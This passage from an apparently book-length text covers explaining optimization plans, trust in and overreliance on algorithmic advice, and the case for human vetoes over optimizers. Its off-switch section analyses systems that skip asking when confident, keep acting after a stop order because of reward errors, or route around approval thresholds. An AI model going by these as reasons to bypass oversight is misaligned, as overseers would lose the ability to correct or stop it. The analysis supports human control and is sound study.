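Instead of explaining each plan afterwards, an analyst can restrict the choice of plans to a rule that people can follow. If only the profit on desks varies, the workshop needs just three plans:

- below $20 per desk, make 40 shelves;
- from $20 to $40, make 20 of each;
- above $40, make 30 desks.

This rule doesn't reduce the quality of the solution, because one of the three plans is always optimal. Larger problems have far too many possible optimal plans for a short rule to cover.

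Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, measured how much performance is lost when a short rule chooses the plan. Their program picks two or four plans in advance, along with one or two yes-or-no questions that determine which plan to use. On artificial road networks, they compared this with choosing freely between the same number of routes. With enough past data, the rule did as well as free choice with two routes and about three percentage points worse on their scale with four.

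On that scale, 0 means no better than always driving the same route, and 100 means finding the best route every time. Real traffic in Chicago was much harder. The researchers took 4,363 snapshots of traffic speeds over 46 days, built rules from half of them and tested the rules on the other half. Rules with two routes scored 12, and rules with four scored 18. The rules a driver would find easiest to remember, which used only the time and the day of the week, scored below 3. The scores do not show how many minutes the rules lost. If the best route is only slightly faster than the usual one, a driver following low-scoring rules loses little time, and a company might accept that in return for routes its drivers can predict.

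### Chat systems that answer "why?"

A manager may have to wait days for an analyst to answer questions about a plan. In *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023) built OptiGuide, an optimization agent for the people who plan server deliveries to Microsoft's data centres. When a planner asks what would happen without a certain supplier, OptiGuide adds a constraint excluding that supplier and runs the solver again, so the explanation comes from an actual calculation.

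Li and colleagues tested OptiGuide with GPT-4 on five kinds of problem. A type of question counted as passed only if OptiGuide got every variant right. It passed 93 percent of types when its instructions contained examples of the same type, but at most 84 percent when they contained only examples of other types. Like other agents, it sometimes wrote code that ran but was wrong, and it could misread an ambiguous request such as "fifteen days earlier". In *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report about 90 percent accuracy in regular use there. They also estimate a 23 percent saving in the time planners spent investigating delivery plans, but don't explain how they reached that figure.

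OptiChat works with optimization models from many fields. For four types of question, its language model mostly selects from functions written by experts. For "why not" questions, the language model writes its own code, because people can ask about any alternative. Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat on 172 questions about 24 optimization models. The figures below are for o3, the most accurate of the four language models tested.

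| Type of question | Correct with o3 | Correct without the ready-made functions |
|---|---|---|
| Find a value in the plan | 97.4% | 84.6% |
| How sensitive is the result to small changes? | 94.4% | 0% |
| Why is there no feasible plan? | 89.7% | 33.3% |
| What if this changes? | 87.2% | 92.3% |
| Why not this alternative? | 78.4% | no such functions |

Newer language models probably do better, especially at writing code, but a wrong "why not" answer can be hard to notice. Suppose the manager asks about 30 desks and the language model mistakenly requires 30 shelves instead. The best plan is then 10 desks and 30 shelves, which earns the same $900 as the plan the manager asked about, so the profit figure wouldn't reveal the mistake. Chen and colleagues found a few such cases, so they checked the constraints by hand as well as the totals. A chat system can guard against this by showing the whole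 alternative plan next to the profit.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

These tests measure whether the answers are correct, but not whether a manager who reads them approves better plans. Research on other kinds of AI advice gives reason to doubt that reading them helps.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews as positive or negative and answer questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People with this help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

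In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs meant to make people think harder about an AI's explanations. The 199 participants made choices about nutrition, and some designs had them decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion. These designs reduced overreliance, or following wrong advice, compared with simply showing an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

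In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

Bansal and colleagues studied prediction tasks, where an explanation may highlight the words that influenced the AI but cannot prove its answer right. The mazes are closer to optimization because a person can trace the proposed path, just as a manager can add up the hours and panels in a plan. The two shadow prices then prove that no plan in the model earns more. The maze results therefore suggest that managers will use a list of three conflicting promises and ignore a long sensitivity report, though nobody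 in these experiments was approving an optimal plan.

Explanations in optimization use the same data as the plan, a weakness that the mazes lack. Suppose ten of the workshop's 60 panels are water-damaged, so that the best plan for the remaining 50 is 10 desks and 30 shelves. All the explanations above are still correct for 60 panels, and a persuasive one could make the manager more willing to sign a plan that the workshop cannot carry out. An explanation that mentions the 60 panels at least gives someone who has seen the damage a chance to object.

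Leigh, Letsios and colleagues (2025) study a situation closer to the manager's in *Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)*. They asked 28 employees of Terranova, a software company for utilities, to repair work schedules that broke a rule or wasted time. Each person answered half the questions by hand and half with a tool that showed what was wrong with a schedule and why. Answers were right 74 percent of the time with the tool and 54 percent by hand, and the median time per question fell from 368 seconds by hand to 71 with the tool.

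But the tool also suggested specific changes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggestions. The tool's own standards also determined which schedules counted as correct. On one question it recommended a schedule that wasn't the best available, and every respondent gave a finishing time that was optimal by those standards. On another it kept suggesting a move that didn't solve the problem, and only 29 percent of answers were right. Its users were faster and usually did better, but they had trouble when it was wrong, which is when a manager's approval matters most.

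Some plans are also easier to understand than others, even before anyone explains them. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) showed 73 people pairs of equally good ways to pack items into bins and asked which was easier to understand. People tended to prefer packings that sorted items and bins by size, kept the contents of each bin simple, and were close to what someone would get by following a simple packing rule. The effects were modest, and the study did not test whether people could spot a bad packing. How a recommendation is displayed can also affect whether managers follow it, as the fashion chain Zara found with its prices. Still, sorting a plan before showing it, or having the solver return the simplest of several tied plans, does not worsen the objective.

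## Trusting a recommendation too much or too little

A manager who understands a plan still has to decide whether to follow it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, supplied much of the vocabulary for describing how that decision goes wrong. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, such as signing a timetable that the manager could have ruled out by glancing at the map. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, such as planning every route by hand because the software once produced a bad one.

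*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something, while reliance is the act of following the system. A dispatcher who distrusts a routing program may follow it anyway because there is no time to check, and one who trusts it may still change a route because a customer has just phoned.

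Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See say trust should also have resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's ability. A planner who correctly believes that a program is right 80 percent of the time has calibrated trust, but can't tell from that alone which 20 percent of its recommendations to reject.

### Two planners with the same acceptance rate

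Adherence, the share of recommendations carried out unchanged, is easy to calculate from a company's records, but it is a poor measure of whether planners rely on recommendations appropriately. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right and two planners each accept 90, both have 90% adherence, even if one rejected 10 wrong recommendations and the other rejected 10 right ones.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
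|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14 | 18 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 6 | 2 |
| Right decisions, if every rejection reverses the outcome | 82 | 74 |

The algorithm alone would have made 80 right decisions, so planner A improves on it and planner B does worse. Planner A accepts 95 percent of the right recommendations and 70 percent of the wrong ones. Planner B accepts 90 percent of both, and could have done as well by rejecting ten recommendations at random. To see this difference, a company needs to measure how often each planner accepts wrong recommendations and how often each rejects right ones.

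When an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases, a planner adds one right decision by rejecting a wrong recommendation and loses one by rejecting a right recommendation. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one, the planner improves on the algorithm only if they are more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the algorithm is right 95 percent of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely.

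In practice, a planner who rejects a bad timetable may not find a good one. If only half of planner A's replacements for wrong recommendations work, the total drops from 82 to 79. Plans also vary in how good or bad they are, so one mistaken rejection may cost $5 and another $50,000. A company rarely learns what would have happened under the plan it rejected, so much of the evidence on reliance comes from experiments where the researchers know which answers are good.

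### Thirty pilots and a computer's route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to choose new routes for aircraft heading into storms. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. All of them had a program that worked out fuel, arrival times and the best altitudes for any route they drew. Ten pilots had only this program, so they had to sketch every route themselves. Ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The other ten had both tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route as soon as each case began.

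The program treated weather forecasts as certain, a flaw the researchers knew about. In the third of the four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it therefore suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together. A route further west was better.

| Pilots, out of ten, who chose | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
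| Case 1: the computer's route, one of several reasonable ones | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: the more efficient side of the storm, which the computer favoured | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a separate report on the experiment, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots out of ten and one out of ten. If the design made no difference, chance would divide those five pilots at least this unevenly between the two groups about 30 percent of the time.

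The first case gives firmer evidence that seeing a ready answer changes how people search. Four of the ten pilots who could only sketch worked out routes both north and south of the storm, and none of the other 20 did. Sketching pilots chose the route one leg at a time, which led them to zoom in on the map at one turning point, where they could see how close the short route came to the storm. Six of them chose a wider path in case the forecast was wrong. Most pilots who had a computer's route looked at it on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it. The researchers had not foreseen this result because they, too, had overlooked the forecast's uncertainty when they designed the case.

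In the third case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions still worked out more than one kind of route, compared with five of those who could only sketch. But several of the nine rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, then went back to the computer's route without asking what would happen if the storms beside it moved. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. These pilots had treated the suggestion as the default and ruled out the alternative over a single fault. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this behavior. One pilot arrived at the poor route without any suggestion, by repeatedly picking the next leg that looked best.

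Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports two forms of it in a simulated flight task. People missed events when a usually reliable aid failed to point them out, and they followed its wrong advice even when dependable instruments contradicted it.

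Taking the suggestions away would have caused other mistakes. In the second case, four of the pilots who could only sketch turned south into headwinds, which used about 3 percent more fuel and added eight minutes. Three of the pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should instead show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They warn that users may then overlook a better route that isn't on the screen. A planning department could do something similar by having its solver produce two quite different timetables.

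### Rejecting an algorithm that has made a mistake

People also ignore algorithms that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, in some cases their own. One task was to forecast how well business students would do. Before choosing, some participants saw how the model performed, some saw how a person performed, and others saw both or neither. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

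In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, avoiding the model was a mistake because its forecasts were more accurate than people's. A planner outside the laboratory may have more reason to react strongly to an error. If the software plans one route over a closed bridge, it lacks data on closures, and every route that crosses a river becomes doubtful. The planner can sensibly distrust those routes and keep using the rest, whereas participants in the experiments had to accept or reject the model as a whole.

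In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to forecast students' scores on a standardized test, using either a model's forecasts or their own. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts, even by a few points, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Those who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process. Because the model was more accurate than the participants, using it more also improved their results.

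A tight limit on adjustments keeps people from doing much damage to a good forecast, but it also keeps them from repairing a bad one. Someone who can move a forecast by at most two points can't correct a 20-point error. An organization could use this finding to win acceptance for a system while giving its staff almost no authority over it.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. In one task they guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw some advice, and guessed again. The usual measure in such experiments is the weight of advice:

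$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}.$$

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, reads advice of 170 and settles on 165 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

Differences in the choices people faced explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were also fairly willing to use a model they had not yet seen at work. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between its estimate and their own, instead of between its estimate and a stranger's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

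Experienced planners have their own opinions about most plans and remember the software's failures, conditions similar to those that lead to aversion. A new employee who has neither may accept too many of the software's recommendations. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people underused AI predictions mainly because they overrated their own information, and less because they underrated the AI. If the same is true of planners, showing them a record of their own past errors might help more than another demonstration of the software's accuracy.

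### Can users tell a good solver from a poor one?

Solvers are hard to judge because few users can follow the calculation or tell whether a better plan exists. Lee and See recommended that designers show a system's intermediate results so that operators can understand its work. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, tested this on 28 people, half of whom knew something about optimization or delivery routing. The participants examined plans meant to minimize the total distance electricians travel to customers. One solver's plans were near-optimal and another's were 30 percent worse. With feedback, participants also saw each solver's successive plans and a line that fell as the distance shrank.

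The feedback raised trust in the poor solver and left trust in the good one about the same. Five of the 28 participants trusted the poor solver more than the good one when neither came with feedback, and 13 did when both came with it, including six of the 14 experts. One participant took the falling line on the feedback chart as "a sign that the optimisation is going in the right direction", which was true of both solvers. The researchers had scaled the charts so that the lines fell about equally steeply, because people in a trial run had judged the solvers by the slope. A chart with a common scale, or with a line marking the best possible distance, might have misled fewer people. Still, many commercial products could show a similar falling line, and such a line shows only that the last plan is better than the first.

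In a second study, Liu and colleagues let some participants test the plans. They added a solver whose plans were 15 percent worse than the best, and divided 30 participants into three groups. One group could only look at the plans. Another could drag customers to a different electrician or a different place in the route and see the new distance. The third could also press a button that put one electrician's visits into the best order.

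Five of the ten people who could only look at the plans trusted the 15-percent-worse solver more than the good one, but nobody with the button did. People with the button trusted the good solver more, and the worse solver less, than people who could only look. People tried to improve each plan and trusted the solver more when they failed. With the button, they improved about three of the good solver's six plans and five of the worse solver's six. People who could only drag made somewhat fewer improvements.

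An organization could easily add this test to almost any solver, although people without a background in optimization took longer over each plan with it. But the participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 and never had to carry out a plan, so Liu and colleagues measured an attitude and not reliance. The test also detects only one kind of failure, a plan that could be shorter. Suppose the software has no rule that a certain customer needs an electrician with a special licence. A manager who drags visits around will find no shorter plan and may trust the faulty one more. The modellers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed ask people who know the work to criticize a draft, which is more likely to expose the missing rule.

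### The same weight for every forecast

People who neither accept nor reject advice outright often compromise between it and their own opinion. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) studied this in an online experiment where people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants sometimes had private information, meaning facts that the algorithm lacked. They showed a bias towards what the paper calls naïve advice-weighting, which means averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's and keeping the weights nearly constant, whether or not they have private information.

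Suppose a shop manager orders crates of lemonade. An algorithm correctly predicts demand of 100 crates on a normal day, while the manager tends to guess 20 too low. A street festival, which is not in the algorithm's data, raises demand by 60.

| Forecast | Normal day | Festival day |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 100 | 100 |
| Manager alone | 80 | 140 |
| Half of each | 90 | 120 |
| Algorithm, plus 60 for the festival | 100 | 160 |
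| Actual demand | 100 | 160 |

On the normal day the manager should have left the algorithm's forecast alone, and on the festival day the manager followed it too closely. To see why no fixed weight works, write $a$ for the algorithm's forecast, $p$ for the effect of the private information and $e$ for the manager's error about everything else. Actual demand is $a+p$, and the manager's own forecast is $a+e+p$. If the algorithm gets weight $w$, the error of the compromise is

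$$w\,a+(1-w)(a+e+p)-(a+p)=(1-w)\,e-w\,p.$$

A high weight $w$ on the algorithm's forecast reduces the manager's ordinary error, but it also discounts what the manager knows about the festival. A low $w$ keeps both the knowledge and the error. The manager can avoid this trade-off by starting from the algorithm's forecast and changing it only for the festival.

In the experiment, constant weighting raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. Telling people which facts the algorithm used cut error by 25 percent in a second experiment, even though its calculations stayed hidden. Knowing this may keep people from counting the same fact twice. In the lemonade example, if the algorithm already includes the festival, its forecast is 160, and a manager who doesn't know this may add 60 again and order 220. In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues cut error by 34 percent by steering people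 away from averaging and towards changing the forecast only to account for private information. This method requires people to recognize what counts as private information, and a manager who finds a "special reason" to change the forecast every day would be guessing again.

People can also count shared evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a decision-maker who imperfectly combines private information with an AI recommendation. One error they consider is correlation neglect, which means treating related evidence as independent. Suppose a manager starts from even odds of selling out, then raises the estimate to 80 percent after looking at last year's sales. An algorithm using the same sales data also gives 80 percent. The chance is still 80 percent, because the algorithm added no new evidence. A manager who treats the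 two estimates as independent would multiply the odds of four to one by four to one and get 16 to one, or 94 percent.

### Matching an AI's confidence to the user's own

An AI could help by stating how sure it is of each prediction. The usual standard is that events given an 80 percent probability should happen 80 percent of the time. A figure that meets this standard can still mislead someone who combines it with their own judgement. In the following invented example, a planner decides whether to order extra stock, which pays off if the chance of running out is above two thirds. The cells show how often the stock actually runs out.

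| | AI figure: 60% | AI figure: 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Planner thinks a shortage unlikely | 70% | 65% |
| Planner thinks a shortage likely | 50% | 95% |

If the planner holds each opinion equally often, both AI figures are right on average. But when the planner thinks a shortage is unlikely, the best policy is, surprisingly, to order when the AI's figure is 60 percent and not when it is 80 percent.

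Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study systems that avoid this problem. They use "alignment" to mean that the event never becomes less likely when the person's confidence and the AI's confidence both stay the same or rise. This is narrower than a match between a system's objective and people's wishes. Under this condition, the best policy is to act only when the AI's confidence reaches a cutoff, and people need to learn just one cutoff for each level of their own confidence. With four levels of human confidence and 13 levels of AI confidence, that means learning four cutoffs instead of 52 combinations.

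Corvelo Benz and colleagues judge a learning method by its regret, the total benefit it loses compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With $H$ levels of human confidence, $B$ AI figures and $T$ decisions, every learning method has some problem on which its expected regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{HBT}$. Under perfect alignment, a simple method keeps expected regret to the order of $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, so finer AI figures no longer slow learning.

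They then ran learning programs on recorded answers from two studies, one of them a card game with 703 players. Programs that looked for cutoffs generally learned with less regret than one that treated every combination separately, although alignment was imperfect. The exception was guessing people's incomes from census data, where the outcome did not become steadily more likely as the AI's confidence rose. Because only programs did the learning, it remains open whether a planner would find the cutoffs as quickly.

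The theory also assumes that the person finds out after every decision what the right choice was. A planner who orders too little stock will see it run out, but a district that rejects a timetable never learns how it would have worked. A solver also doesn't normally attach a probability to its plan. It may report that the plan is optimal, which a user could easily mistake for complete confidence that the plan will work.

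## The argument for letting people overrule an optimizer

Planners sometimes reject good recommendations, and an organization could prevent this by taking away their power to reject any. The best-known argument against doing so comes from research on robots with an off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show that a machine that serves a person's goals without knowing exactly what they are has a reason to let that person stop it. The argument needs three premises, the last of which is implicit in the game's payoffs:

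1. The system's goal is whatever is best for the person, and it is uncertain what that is.
2. The person approves plans that are good for them and vetoes plans that are bad, so the answer carries information that the system lacks.
3. Asking costs nothing.

If all three hold, proposing a plan and waiting for an answer is, on average, at least as good as carrying the plan out at once.

The game is a small example of an assistance game, which the same researchers had defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows the formula for it. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible formulas and updates them as it observes the person. In one example, the person makes two office supplies, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip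 is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, someone working alone would make two paperclips. But a machine that saw this might infer a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The person does better by making one of each, to signal that the preference is weak. Such games are hard to solve at realistic sizes. Earlier studies mostly used around ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) attempts a game with about 10<sup>400</sup>.

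### What a veto is worth

Let $U$ be a plan's true value to the person, compared with doing nothing, which counts as zero. Acting at once earns $E[U]$ on average. A perfect judge approves the plan when $U$ is positive and vetoes it when $U$ is negative, so deferring earns $E[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never smaller than $U$ or than zero,

$$E[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(E[U],\,0).$$

Deferring is strictly better if the plan might turn out either good or bad.

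Suppose a system is about to introduce a new school timetable whose value is normally distributed with a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5. Acting at once earns 2. With $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ for the standard normal distribution function and density, deferring earns

$$E[\max(U,0)]=2\,\Phi(0.4)+5\,\varphi(0.4)\approx 3.15.$$

The timetable is harmful in about 34 percent of cases, and vetoing it in those cases adds 1.15 points on average.

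Real judges make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model a person who picks the worse option with some fixed probability. If the judge errs at random in a share $e$ of cases, deferring earns

$$(1-e)\cdot 3.15-e\cdot 1.15=3.15-4.30\,e,$$

which is more than 2 only while $e$ is below about 27 percent. The threshold falls quickly as the system becomes surer of the plan's value:

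| Standard deviation of $U$ (mean 2) | Deferring to a perfect judge | Gain over acting at once | Deferring pays if random errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.07 | 3.07 | 38% |
| 5 | 3.15 | 1.15 | 27% |
| 2 | 2.17 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 1 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 0.4% |

A system that is certain of a plan's value gains nothing by asking a person, and does worse if the person might answer wrongly. Sometimes this is the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In the researchers' calculations, a system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it ask more and achieve less, so designers can't solve the problem by making every system as uncertain as possible.

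### People who err in a pattern

Few people make mistakes at random, and the kind of mistake they make affects the value of deferring to them. If the system would otherwise act at once, the gain from letting a person veto its plan is the harm prevented by correct vetoes minus the value lost to mistaken ones. Approving a bad plan doesn't reduce that gain, because the system would have carried out the plan anyway.

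A superintendent who vetoes every timetable worth less than 3 points is wrong in 23 percent of cases. Deferring to this superintendent still earns 2.80, because the good timetables lost are worth little, whereas random errors at the same rate would reduce it to 2.14. Another superintendent misses the harm in timetables worth less than −5 but judges all others correctly. This superintendent is wrong in only 8 percent of cases, yet deferring earns less, 2.57. An error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether someone should have a veto, and field studies of overrides need to measure what each override gained or lost.

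A system might also learn to infer what people want despite their mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a system with a correct model of a person can infer the person's preferences from all their orders so far and, on average, do at least as well as one that obeys each order. If the person is not perfectly rational, the system can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying.

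The proof assumes that the system's model includes exactly the attributes the person might care about. In simulations, systems missing some attributes obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. For example, if a scheduling system has no variable for siblings at different schools, it may treat a parent's objection about them as a mistake. Systems with irrelevant extra attributes erred towards obedience and still outperformed blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for now, designers should err on the side of obedience. They also suggest a trial period in which the system obeys every order and checks whether its model could have explained each one. If the model often could not, the system should keep obeying.

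### A system that is sure of the wrong objective

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant's estimate of what a hotel booking is worth to its user is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user judges perfectly. If the user's answer is misleading in more than about 1.2 percent of cases, booking without asking is better by the assistant's own estimate. This is reasonable if the estimate is sound. But the argument was appealing partly because it didn't require anyone to specify the right objective, and it now depends on someone specifying the right probabilities.

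Neth also points out that learning a person's answer is different from deferring to it. If 2 percent of answers were misleading, the assistant would book the hotel even after hearing "no". So software that consults a manager before every decision may still give the manager no control.

Orders can fail to correct a system even when it learns from them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps someone build one of two block shapes and interprets each move as if the person were working alone. Suppose the robot initially assigns the right shape a 30 percent probability. The person's most informative move also fits the wrong shape, so it raises this probability only to 46 percent, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot initially assigns the wrong shape a probability above two thirds, nothing the person does at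 that point can prevent this. The proposed remedy is for the robot to interpret moves as deliberate signals, which identifies the goal in one step, but only if each goal can have its own distinguishing move.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a system has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward formula. In half of those cases, the error makes the system count a loss of 50 as a gain of 54, and it goes ahead even if the person orders it to stop. These cases lower the person's average score by 2.5 points. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the system. Adding a separate piece of code that always obeys an order to stop brings the person's average score to 0.9. But this protection fails if the system can gain by avoiding the situations in which the stop order works.

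Carey therefore recommends a small, verified module that can stop the system even when much of the rest is wrong. The trial period that Milli and colleagues propose would not be enough, because a system that can't distinguish two actions might predict every order correctly during the trial and then keep choosing the worse action.

### When the system knows more than the person

Even a perfectly rational person can judge a plan only on what they know. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant with a program for deleting files. The user knows which operating system the computer has, and the assistant knows which system the program suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth zero.

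| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving only on the new system, which earns 1 on average. The pair earns 1.75 if the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one. If the assistant can tell the user which program it has, the user can approve exactly the two good combinations and earn 2.

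Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the system can tell the person everything it has observed. Sharing only part of that information can have the opposite effect. In one variant, the assistant should ask less often when the user is told more about the operating system. Explanations therefore have a further purpose, since a manager who learns about the roadworks behind a strange route can better judge whether to veto it.

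### The cost of asking

Asking takes a person's time and delays the plan. In the timetable example, if the time and delay together are worth more than 1.15 points, they outweigh the gain from asking even a perfect judge. With a standard deviation of 1, a hundredth of a point is enough. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug, which would be safe but practically useless. Asking about a long plan all at once takes fewer questions, but long plans are harder to judge, so the person makes more mistakes.

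A system that can make many proposals may have a reason to stay on after an order to shut down, because its next proposal might be a good one. Freedman and Gleave remove this reason by letting the person answer "wait", which rejects one proposal without switching the system off. A planner likewise needs a way to reject today's route without turning off the routing software.

How often software should ask for approval also depends on how easily people can undo its decisions. Software that reroutes vans every few minutes can act first and accept corrections later. A program that sets a school timetable should wait for approval, because families will arrange jobs and child care around the timetable.

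### What carries over to an ordinary solver

The incentives in these games do not exist in an ordinary solver. The school formula has fixed weights and assigns no probability to their being right. If the superintendent rejects a timetable, the next run returns the same one, or one that scores equally well, unless someone changes the model. But a solver doesn't resist correction either. If the superintendent fixes Everett's start at 8:40, the solver finds the best timetable that meets this condition.

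The same arithmetic applies, with the designers' uncertainty in place of the system's. The designers don't know how well the formula matches what people want, but they can estimate from past plans how much harm vetoes prevented and how much value they destroyed. An ordinary solver has no approval step, so the designers have to build one. In line with Carey's advice, they can make the program that sends start times to the bus company reject any timetable the superintendent hasn't signed. That check works even if the objective, the data and the constraints are all wrong.

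A solver can produce a plan that avoids a human check if the check appears in its model. Suppose a company requires a signature for orders above $10,000, and its purchasing model includes the cost of the two-day delay for a signature. The cheapest plan may then split an $18,000 order into two $9,000 orders, which nobody reviews. Designers can prevent this by applying the limit to each supplier's weekly total.

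### Authority and accountability

So far, the case for a veto depends on the person's judgement being good enough, and it weakens as systems improve. It also can't settle who should have the veto. The off-switch game has only one person, whose goal is also the system's. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies machines that serve several people with different goals, and warns that those people may misrepresent what they want. Even honest vetoes can serve the wrong interests. For example, a transport office would veto a timetable that left it one point worse off, even if families would be ten points better off.

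A separate argument is based on the right to decide. A timetable determines when thousands of children get up, and families cannot each negotiate with a solver. They can reasonably demand that someone who answers to them, such as a superintendent whom an elected board can dismiss, make the decision. They keep that right even if a program becomes more accurate than the superintendent, just as patients may refuse an operation even if surgeons can judge its benefits better. The superintendent also needs a veto to be held accountable fairly, because it is unfair to blame someone for a timetable they had no power to stop. If nobody has that power, a parent who asks why school starts at 7:15 will find no one who can both explain the time and change it.

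The comparison with patients is imperfect, because patients decide about their own bodies and a superintendent decides mostly for other people. That authority doesn't entitle a superintendent to reject a fair timetable as a favour to friends, so anyone who uses the veto should have to give reasons.

Keeping a person in charge can also make the results worse. If the standard deviation is 1 and the superintendent errs at random in 5 percent of cases, deferring earns about 1.91 points instead of 2. Losing less than 5 percent of a timetable's value seems acceptable in exchange for having someone who answers for it. The same percentage loss would be much harder to defend in ambulance dispatch, where people could die as a result.

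A manager can be accountable for plans without signing each one. A company can let delivery routes run overnight without review if a named manager chose that arrangement, answers for its results and can end it. But a signature alone does not ensure accountability, because a manager who has two minutes to approve 300 routes takes the blame for them without any real control. A legal duty to keep a human in the loop does not fix this unless it also gives the manager enough time and information to reject a plan.

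## What happened when managers could override the algorithm

A company can most reliably measure how much its managers' overrides help or hurt by carrying out some of them, ignoring others at random, and comparing the results. A car-parts retailer and the online fashion shop Zalando have both done this. Other companies have only records of past decisions, which are weaker evidence of the overrides' effects but more useful for understanding why people overrule a program.

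### Car parts that buyers wanted to keep

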